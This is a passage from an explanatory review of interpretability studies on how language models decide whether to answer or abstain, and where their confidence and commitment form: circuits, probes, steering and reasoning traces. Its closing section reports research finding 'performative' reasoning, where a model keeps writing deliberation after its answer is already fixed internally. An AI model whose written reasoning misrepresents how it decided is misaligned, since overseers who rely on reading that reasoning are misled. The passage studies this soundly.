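The components are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and κ covers the few terms that come from neither. A positive v pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. (The model rescales the vector before computing the scores, so the researchers hold that scale fixed to keep the sum valid.)

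One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples is a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of 7.94. The table groups the 20 largest contributions from the components the researchers identified as important.

| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward block in layer 19 | +8.27 |
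| Nine other components that favour answering | +4.35 |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 21 and 27 | −5.02 |
| Eight other components that favour abstaining | −3.07 |
| Everything else in the network | +3.41 |
| **Margin** | **+7.94** |

Without the contribution from layer 19, the sum would be −0.33 and the model would narrowly abstain. This is only arithmetic, because actually removing that block would also change the later layers. The example also shows a weakness of the KUQ benchmark, which treats the question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, although many people would consider "yes" a reasonable reply.

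### What the sign of the margin shows

Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Models still favoured answering on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also favoured abstaining on about 29% of answerable questions. That figure was 45% for Qwen 3.5 9B, so a general tendency to abstain explains much of its low rate of unsupported answers.

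The sign of the margin agrees with the whole response 97.6% of the time. Under greedy decoding, a positive margin means that the first token is not one of the 17 abstention openers, so the 97.6% measures only how reliably the first word indicates whether the rest of the response will answer or abstain. In most of the exceptions, the model began with an answer and then abstained.

The margin also exists only after the last layer, when the model has finished computing the first word. It shows that the choice is usually settled by the time the model starts writing. Finding out whether it was settled sooner requires looking at earlier layers.

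### Finding the circuit

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's own weights alone and trained only the gates, in three stages:

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they trained the gates again with an added pressure to open.
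3. Starting from the same settings, they trained them with an added pressure to close.

The gate of an irrelevant component closes under pressure to close and opens under pressure to open. A component counts as answering if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and as abstaining if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. The researchers kept the answering and abstaining components that had the same role in at least eight of ten runs and called them the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Its contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin about 88% of the time.

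The names "answering" and "abstaining" can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, not to whether each contribution is positive or negative. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstaining, although it promotes answering on both. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as answering, although its only effect is to promote abstention where abstention is right.

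When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components by a factor of up to three, models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effects.

Removing the abstaining components made models answer more, as one would expect, with 17.1% of all test questions switching from abstention to an answer and 7.8% switching the other way. Unexpectedly, removing the answering components also made models answer more, with 31.7% of questions switching to an answer and only 3.4% to abstention. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering components help separate the two kinds of question, and the AUROC did fall by an average of 0.17 without them. Given the labelling rule, another possible explanation is that some of these components promote abstention.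 Removing important components may also garble the output, and a garbled first word would count as an answer because every token outside the list of 17 does.

### Early answering, late abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the running total of the contributions from layer to layer, comparing unanswerable questions that models wrongly answered with those on which they rightly abstained. In both groups, the total rose in favour of answering until about 80% of the way through the network. It then fell steeply below zero when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when the model answered, before starting to drop. This comparison doesn't depend on the disputed labels, and it is the best evidence that abstention acts as a late correction.

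Counting components gives weaker support. The first 80% of the network had, on average, 1.8 answering components for every abstaining one. The average depths of the two kinds differed by 13% of the network in Gemma 3 12B and 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

The further claim that the correction is often too weak rests partly on extreme amplification. Multiplying the answering components by ten or more almost eliminated mistaken abstentions in most models, but multiplying the abstaining components by 1,000 did not do the same for unsupported answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 22.4% to 17.9% at three times normal strength but was back at 22.4% at 1,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues infer that abstaining components alone cannot guarantee abstention. At 1,000 times normal strength, however, the amplified component overwhelms nearly everything else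 in the running vector, so the first word has little to do with the question, and nonsense again counts as an answer. The results at lower strengths are more informative, and there the abstaining components did reduce unsupported answers.

Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the correction is sometimes too strong. These models also decline nearly a third of the questions they could answer from the information given. A better explanation may be that the model's final sum loses some of the information in the components that would help it choose. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components, and it judged answerability correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

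Most of that improvement came from KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.5% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 70.4% to 77.4% on MuSiQue. KUQ's open research problems and questions about the future tend to look different from ordinary factual questions, so the classifier may partly be detecting the type of question. The smaller gains on the other two benchmarks are harder to explain this way.

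This pattern can be reconciled with the findings on Claude, where declining is the default and recognition removes it. The apparent conflict arises from treating the default as the first step, when it is only what the model does if nothing opposes it. "Can't answer" features could be active from an early layer but affect the scores of output words only near the end. However, the studies examined different models, and Claude's circuit concerns names, while many of the questions used by Nguyen and colleagues depend on a missing passage or document. Different models, or different reasons for abstaining, may simply involve different mechanisms.

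### Impossible questions and safety refusal

A model may answer despite having information that it should decline because correction is weak or badly matched. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) proposes another explanation, that the information does not reach the mechanism that produces refusals. The paper studies problems that break a formal rule, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, or a Python command that applies a text operation to a number. Models sometimes answer 0 to the first and "True" to the second.

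Du and Hu built 800 pairs of math problems and 800 pairs of programming problems, each with an answerable and an impossible version, and ran them on 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the 100 directions along which activations for answerable problems vary most, which mainly reflect topic and format, and then took the difference between the average activations for impossible and answerable problems, as in the probes described earlier. The resulting direction separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.939, before the model had written anything. A comparison of hard and easy answerable problems gave only 0.61, so the direction is not just a measure of difficulty.

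Du and Hu then compared this direction with the direction for safety refusal, obtained from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130. When they did not remove topic and format, the average was 0.240, which they attribute mostly to features of the prompts unrelated to impossibility.

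A low cosine is not very surprising, because abstention and safety refusal have such different grounds. Du and Hu therefore made a more relevant comparison using only the impossible problems. They compared cases where the model detected that something was wrong and cases where it answered anyway. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction across their six main combinations of model and subject. The model's internal representation of impossibility is thus only partly aligned with its behaviour.

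Steering along the impossibility direction can affect what models write. In Mistral 7B, adding the direction made the model object to valid problems, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible ones that it had previously questioned. These effects exceeded those of a random direction by 33 to 44 percentage points. Steering also worked both ways on code in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B, but it worked neither way on mathematics in Qwen3 14B. Even when steering worked, the models rarely wrote phrases like "I cannot" or "I do not know" and were more likely to point out the invalid step.

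Instruction tuning does not seem to produce the separation from safety refusal. Du and Hu compared six instruction-tuned models with base models, and the cosine differed by at most 0.11. The base models also separated impossible from answerable mathematics with an AUROC of about 0.98. The recognition signal therefore comes from the original training on text, as the features for names do.

### Weak correction or failed routing

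The explanations predict different effects from strengthening whatever makes a model abstain. If the late correction targets the right questions but is too weak, amplifying it should mainly reduce unsupported answers. If the recognition signal isn't connected to the correction, amplifying the correction should increase abstention on all kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues' results are closer to the second prediction, since unsupported answers fell by about 10 percentage points and mistaken abstentions rose by about as much. This doesn't establish that the signal is disconnected, because a correctly connected but noisy signal would produce the same trade-off.

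The geometric evidence for failed routing is also incomplete, because a cosine compares two directions at only one layer. A later component can read one direction and write along another, however different they are, just as the features for a known name suppress "can't answer" features in Claude. A large angle therefore doesn't rule out a connection, though a small one would have been good evidence of a shared mechanism. Du and Hu note that they measured only two directions related to abstention and that others could carry the signal.

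The studies that use SQuAD 2.0 report different abstention rates. Nguyen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B favoured abstaining on 40% of the unanswerable questions. When Du and Hu ran the same model and three others on pairs from this dataset, the unsteered models almost never abstained. Differences in the prompts or in what counted as abstention probably explain this, so the way a researcher poses the question may matter as much as any circuit. Adding the impossibility direction on answerable SQuAD questions raised abstention by only 4 to 24 points more than adding a random direction did, so the routing account has little support outside mathematics and code.

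Both explanations may be partly right. A signal that reaches the output through only a few late components would look weak when contributions are summed and poorly aligned when directions are compared. Claude's misfires are a different kind of failure, because the recognition signal itself is misleading. It marks a name as familiar when the model lacks the fact, so a stronger connection from recognition to the response would make the error worse.

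### Questions with an answer that the model gets wrong

Nguyen and colleagues do not try to explain wrong answers to answerable questions, and Du and Hu study only problems with no valid answer. Neither study covers the Rosenblatt question, which has an answer but whose wording does not indicate that a particular model lacks it. A mechanism that detects a missing passage or an undefined cotangent may not detect that the model lacks a fact.

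The research on names comes closer, because it defines "known" by what the model can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, the researchers also compared the activations of a small chat model, Gemma 2B, near the end of the prompt for questions it answered correctly and incorrectly. One feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent the unknown in general. The model still answered all of these questions, and the researchers did not show that the feature can make it decline.

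A false memory is an even harder case. If training has left a model with a strong association between the award and the wrong researcher, the name is familiar, the question is answerable and the model has a candidate answer. The margin could be as large as for a correct answer, with little in these circuits to oppose the wrong one.

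## The view that the verdict comes with the answer

A model can't tell from the Rosenblatt question alone that it misremembers the winner. To detect the mistake, it may have to compare a particular answer with the question, and it has no particular answer until it starts to produce one. Supporters of this view therefore place the verdict at the answer or just after it. On their view, probes applied earlier find at most an estimate of how well the model does on questions of that sort.

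Some of the evidence comes from output probabilities at the commitment step, where the model picks one answer over the alternatives. The rest comes from the post-answer token, where the model first has access to the whole answer.

### The probability of an answer

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the same answer can begin with several different tokens. Yeom and colleagues therefore group the tokens by the answer they begin. They take the dataset's list of accepted answers to a question, usually 5 to 20 of them, add variants with different capitals and spacing, and keep the first token of each. If S(c) is the resulting set of tokens for an answer or "concept" c, the probability mass on c at step t is

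M(t, c) = the sum of P(v | question, text so far) over every token v in S(c)

In one example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which can begin "Cathedral". These add up to 0.490, and the researchers report a total of 0.501, presumably because they also count rarer spellings. About half of the probability belongs to the right answer. But greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, which is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312, so the model begins the wrong answer. If the software sampled from these probabilities instead, it would begin the right answer about half the time.

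Yeom and colleagues told Qwen3.5 9B to answer in complete sentences, to separate the commitment step from the end of the prompt. They lined up 500 responses at the commitment step and tested how well the probability mass on the correct answer distinguished right responses from wrong ones at each position. The AUROC was at chance two or more steps before the commitment step, peaked at that step, and returned to chance within a few steps after it.

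This peak is weak evidence that nothing is settled until the answer arrives, because the measure makes such a peak almost inevitable. The measure counts only the probability that the next token begins the answer. In "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno", the token after "award" is "went", and the probability of "Mich" at that point is close to zero however strongly the model's internal state already favours Sugeno. The test shows where the model writes its answer, but finding out when it settles on one requires a method that can detect the answer before the model writes it.

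The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the wrong responses. The main text reports that the probability mass on the correct answer averages 0.77 at the commitment step even when the model answers wrongly, but an appendix describes it as near zero at every step. An average of 0.77 would mean that the model usually had the right answer available, while a value near zero would mean that it almost never did.

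Probes on activations avoid the timing problem because they can detect information that has not yet reached the output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models write freely and used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They trained probes at many positions to predict whether the answer was correct. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote the words leading up to the answer, and peaked at the answer. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last token of the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response. On mathematics, the figures were 0.72, 0.92 and 0.74.

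These results support a weaker version of the view. The probes predicted correctness better once the model had named an answer, as one would expect if the model evaluates the answer against the question. But they already did much better than chance at the end of the question, so the answer adds to an earlier signal.

A long response may also contain more than one commitment. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, one uncertain token determines the general area of the answer, Britain, and a later one determines the name, "Nicola", while the tokens in between are nearly certain. However, uncertainty is a poor guide to where the model commits to an answer, since the most uncertain token coincided with the commitment step in only 20% of the 500 long responses.

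### Wrong answers when the right one was available

In their main experiment, Yeom and colleagues asked each model 3,000 short-answer questions. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model had placed a mass of at least 0.2 on the correct concept when it committed. Across nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, these failures made up 16% to 47% of all errors, and the share rose with model size in both families. The table shows the results for the Llama models.

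| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token doesn't fit the right answer | First token fits, but the rest goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

The largest model makes fewer errors than the smallest but almost twice as many commitment failures. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but commitment failures also rise with model size at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one.

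The last column of the table is a reason to doubt this. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token fits the correct answer, and the response goes wrong afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine". The measure counts all the probability of "Adam" toward Adam Smith, although much of it may belong to Adam Levine. Suppose the model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Levine" 0.9 and "Smith" 0.1. The mass on the correct concept is 0.6, but the probability of writing "Adam Smith" is only 0.06. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that first-token mass can be high either because the model believes the answer or because another answer starts with the same token.

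In the largest instruction-tuned models, the second token also fits in 77% to 83% of these cases. The paper's example is a response of "George Washington Carver" when the correct answer is "George Washington". But the researchers mark a response as correct if it contains an accepted answer, so they would have marked this one as correct. The errors in this group must be of some other kind, and some may be correct answers in a form missing from the list of accepted answers.

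The other 20% or so of commitment failures are clearer cases, because the model's first token fits no accepted answer. They account for about 3% of all errors in the smallest models and 6% to 10% in the largest. In larger instruction-tuned models, the main cause of these errors is seldom that the right answer's probability is split among spellings, as the Saint Basil's example might suggest. In Qwen3.5 9B, the most probable spelling typically had about 98% of the right answer's total probability, but a wrong token was more probable. In Qwen2.5 72B, the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all spellings of the correct concept combined. Choosing the most probable concept instead of the most probable token would have corrected only about 2% of such errors in the instruction-tuned models with 70 billion parameters or more.

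Most of these cases are therefore less surprising than the term "commitment failure" makes them sound. The model had partial knowledge at best, because it gave some probability to the right answer but more to a wrong one, like a person who narrows a question down to two names and picks the wrong one.

Instruction tuning does make larger models more decisive, even when they are wrong. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models it stayed around 0.30 at every size. Output probabilities are therefore less useful for detecting errors in large instruction-tuned models.

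### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

Multiple-choice questions, unlike open ones, let a researcher separate settling on an answer from producing its first token, because the text of an option is different from its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used this difference to study Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on easy school science questions with four options.

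Researchers trained a probe to identify which option the model chose, using activations at several positions after the list of options. At the line break that ends the list, the probe did well in the middle layers. At the later text "Answer: (", just before the model produces a letter, it did well only in the late layers.

In an ordinary list the second option is always B, so the probe might have learned either the option's place or its letter. Wong and colleagues tested this by shuffling the letters and leaving the options in place. Suppose Michio Sugeno is the second option but is now labelled A. A probe that has learned the place will still output "second", while one that has learned the letter will output "first". At the line break, the probe's output matched the option's place but not its letter, and just before the response the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues infer that the models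 select an option as soon as they have read the list and convert it into a letter later.

Their interventions support only part of this account. They paired prompts that differed in which letter went with the correct option, then took the part of the activations that the four-way probe reads from one prompt and inserted it into the other. This had almost no effect at the line break after the list, and a large effect only at the opening bracket, the last token before the letter. The selected option is readable at the end of the list, but the experiment does not show that the model uses it there.

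A different intervention did work earlier in the text, at the line break that ends each option. There, a simpler probe could predict whether the model would choose that option. Wong and colleagues swapped this single "correct" or "incorrect" signal between two options. In Llama, the swap restored 75% to 87% of the score that the other prompt had given to its letter, and in Qwen it restored 38% to 45%. A judgement about one option can therefore influence the letter that the model later produces, even if it is uncertain where the model combines these judgements.

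The models make these judgements while reading, before they write anything. This fits the idea that a verdict needs an answer to evaluate, but it also shows that the answer can come from the prompt instead of the model. An open question supplies no candidate answers, so the model has to produce one before it can evaluate it in this way.

### Confidence on request or in storage

A model might work out its confidence in an answer only when asked to state it, which Kumaran and colleagues, in their study of verbal confidence, call the just-in-time hypothesis. Under the alternative, cached retrieval, the model assesses the answer automatically, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

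The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate that answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, where the model produced its rating. Because the model's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, any information about confidence at the line break must have formed without access to the request.

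Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model with a direction computed from 25 answers that it had rated highest and 25 that it had rated lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction did not simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering also worked at the answer's last token, but it had no effect at the answer's first token or at the token after the line break.

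Next, they checked whether the line break's activations could restore lost confidence. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which left the model with nothing to assess, and its confidence ratings fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at the line break, at one layer, and left everything else damaged. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

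Kumaran and colleagues tested whether patching had restored a judgement about the answer or only the answer's content. They took the line break's activations from one question and inserted them into the run on another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings. Since the questions and answers in each pair were different, the transplanted activations must have carried something about confidence itself.

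Blocking attention between chosen positions shows how the information travels. The researchers blocked it across 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Connection cut | Ratings that changed | Layers with the greatest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant connection | none |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
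| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then, several layers later, from the line break to the final colon. The final colon does not seem to get information directly from the question or answer.

This is good evidence for stored confidence, but it does not rule out computation on request. The words of the request, more than a hundred tokens in the longer prompt, come between the line break and the final colon, and they too can attend to the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. The line break therefore relays a good part of the information, but later tokens seem to contribute too. The researchers describe stored confidence as the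 main route, not necessarily the only one.

The experiments also had the model reread its answer instead of writing it. A model computes the same activations whether it reads or writes an answer if the preceding text is the same, but here the text differed. The original prompt began with the instructions about confidence, and the new one introduced the answer as one the model had given before, which might itself lead the model to assess it. The results therefore apply directly to a model rereading its own answer, and only by inference to a model writing one.

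### Just before the answer

A model that retrieves a cached confidence could have stored it before answering. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues repeated the interventions at the colon immediately before the answer. Steering the activations there did not change the stated confidence, nor did patching them or replacing them with an average. A linear probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break.

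This is the most direct evidence against placing the whole verdict at the end of the question. But the prompt already contained the answer, so steering just before the answer could not change it. The result shows that stated confidence depends little on information at that position. That information could still determine whether a model answers at all, and steering before the answer does change how often Gemma abstains. A model may use one signal to choose its first word and another to rate the finished answer.

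### First-order and second-order confidence

The question of whether a choice and the confidence in it come from the same signal originated in research on decision-making in humans and animals. On a first-order account, they do, so someone who picks the heavier of two boxes would be confident to the extent that it felt heavier. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the choice, which can conflict with the signal that produced the choice.

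In a language model, the natural first-order signal is the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of these probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's. Together the summaries explained 10% of the variation in confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

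*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares the difference to that between recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would accept (AUROC 0.48). The confidence it had stated earlier was a better predictor (0.74). These figures do not measure whether the model can then supply a better answer.

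The post-answer signal also contains information that an estimate made before the answer lacks. Activations at the line break improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change, even when the researchers also used an estimate of P(IK), the chance of success judged from the question alone. The answer's last token also holds the signal. Replacing the line break's activations with an average left error detection intact, whereas doing the same at the last token severely disrupted it. Replacing both caused more damage in the middle layers than replacing the last token's activations alone. The evaluation therefore seems to begin within the answer, and the line break seems to hold a second copy of at least part of it.

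A purely first-order system could report that its answer was more likely wrong than right, since the winning token can have a probability below one half. In the Saint Basil's example it was only 0.312. The researchers argue that such a system could never conclude that it had made an error, because under greedy decoding its chosen answer always has the highest probability. But that only prevents it from rating a rival token above the one it chose. The better evidence for a second-order signal is that stated confidence predicts Gemma's judgement of its wrong answers when token probabilities don't.

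First-order confidence can still be informative. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested it with simple choices between two options, such as which of two patches in an image has the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the scores of the two answer tokens:

LD = score of A − score of B

If this gap reflects the evidence behind the choice, it should follow a pattern seen in animal experiments. Suppose the model's evidence is d = Δ + ε, where Δ is the true difference between the patches and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right when d is above zero. When Δ is 0.5, the average size of d is 1.01 for correct choices and 0.64 for errors. When Δ is 2, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. So as the task gets easier, the model becomes more confident in its correct choices and less confident in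 its errors. Confidence in errors falls because noise rarely pushes strong evidence far past zero.

A model run twice on the same image gives the same scores, so the researchers produced noise by varying irrelevant details such as the position of the patches. On the contrast task, as the evidence got stronger, the gap in Qwen 2.5 7B grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. Among images of equal difficulty, the model was also more likely to be right when the gap was larger. Four models showed this pattern on three visual tasks and one memory task. In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still helped predict whether the model was right, but the full pattern disappeared.

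For simple choices, a useful measure of confidence is available when the model commits to an answer, without any later evaluation. The findings at the line break are compatible with this, since a model can have both an earlier and a later signal. But they suggest that a model's reply when asked how sure it is reflects mainly the later signal.

### What the later signal measures

A separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they rated their answers.

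The rescaled probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.51 to 0.68, but it was better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer than whether the answer was right. For ratings given as phrases, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for keeping the answer than for correctness, while for option probabilities the difference was about 0.02.

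One explanation is that the models keep answers whose stated confidence exceeds some threshold. In that case, confidence would predict their decisions very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. In two Gemma models, activations just after the answer predicted the later decision, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining.

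The stored signal seems to reflect the model's readiness to keep an answer more than how well the answer fits the question. If it were mainly a measure of fit, it should follow correctness at least as closely as token probabilities do. Readiness to keep an answer would make the signal a verdict in the strongest sense, a decision to commit or abstain, but a less reliable guide to whether the answer is true.

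*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model is more confident in an answer that appears as its own than in one that comes from the user, whether or not the answer is correct. Some wrong answers received confidence close to zero when the user supplied them and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's. An evaluation based only on the question and the answer would not produce this gap. If a model misremembers the Rosenblatt winner, giving the name may itself raise its confidence in that name.

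Most of these experiments concern models that answer without reasoning first. In their study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping activations at the line break after the final answer again changed the model's stated confidence. But replacing those activations with an average did not disrupt the ratings, apparently because the same information was available elsewhere. Probes predicted the rating more accurately as the reasoning went on. At the last token of the reasoning, before the final answer, they did about as well as at the line break.

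## The view that the verdict comes during reasoning

The results for the reasoning model Magistral suggest that part of the basis for the verdict forms between the question and the answer. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each sentence becomes input for the next, so the model can carry out calculations that would not fit into a single pass through the network at the last prompt token. According to this view, the model settles on its answer at some point in the trace and often keeps writing long afterwards.

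### Finding the point where the answer settles

The simplest method is to cut the trace short, make the model answer immediately, and compare this forced answer with the one it gave after the full trace. Repeating the test at every sentence shows when the forced answer stops changing. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the final answer from activations partway through the trace, or ask a separate monitor model to predict it from the unfinished text.

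Suppose a trace on the Rosenblatt question describes the award, compares two possible winners and then names Sugeno. If a forced answer and a probe both give Sugeno from the first sentence, but the monitor can't identify the answer until the last sentence, the written comparison probably had little effect on the choice. If all three methods first give Sugeno at the same point, the text is a better guide to when the model chose its answer.

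### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to study GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The researchers split each trace into sentences. After each sentence i, they closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer and the model's confidence pᵢ, which is the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence:

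i* = the value of i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They also set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and its confidence after the full trace, pₙ. The model has no guess when its confidence is below this threshold. It has a "mid-guess" when its confidence is above the threshold but the forced answer differs from the final one, and a "final guess" when its confidence is above the threshold and the answers match.

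Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The confidences in this example are invented, and the threshold is (0.10 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.53.

| Sentence | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. (no reasoning) | 50 | 0.10 | | no guess |
| 1. "33 of them are divisible by 3." | 33 | 0.30 | +0.20 | no guess |
| 2. "20 are divisible by 5, which makes 53." | 53 | 0.56 | +0.26 | mid-guess |
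| 3. "But that counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice." | 47 | 0.95 | +0.39 | final guess |
| 4. "So there are 47." | 47 | 0.96 | +0.01 | final guess |
| 5. "Wait, let me list the multiples of 15." | 47 | 0.94 | −0.02 | final guess |
| 6. "15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. Yes, six." | 47 | 0.96 | +0.02 | final guess |

The boundary is sentence 3, halfway through the trace. A weakness of this definition is that the boundary can mark a guess that the model later drops. If the model had been 0.90 sure of 53 after sentence 2, the largest rise, and so the boundary, would have come there. This did not happen in a test on AIME 2025, where the forced answer at the boundary matched the final answer in every trace that the researchers kept.

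Confidence in real traces tends to jump rather than climb gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, it was mostly close to either its starting or final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, a ratio reported only for that model and dataset. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across the datasets, it came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's traces and 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's.

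The text before the boundary often records real changes of answer. GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces averaged 688 tokens when they contained a mid-guess and 306 when they went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem several times, it mostly made the same mid-guesses, so these wrong guesses seem to come from the problem rather than from random sampling.

To compare the two sides of the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by 1 to 5. In one condition they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

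| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary do more harm, but the comparison is uneven. The model still had an intact calculation to rely on when the errors came later, whereas the shortened traces had no later text that might have repaired the damage. In the harsher test, errors after the boundary still changed the answer in 28% of runs. That is too often for the text after the boundary to be "epiphenomenal" in that test, as Scalena and colleagues call it, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer.

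The choice of traces also limits the conclusions. The researchers dropped any trace on a question that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and any trace that raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. These filters make sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but they prevent the study from showing how often the answer is fixed from the start. They also remove almost every trace that ends in a wrong answer, so we can learn little from the results about how models settle on mistakes.

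### Reasoning after the answer is already readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the earliest signals on questions that a model can answer without reasoning. They applied all three methods to traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond. Every question had four options. They told the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

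On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well above chance from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing out deliberation after its answer can be read from its internal state. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

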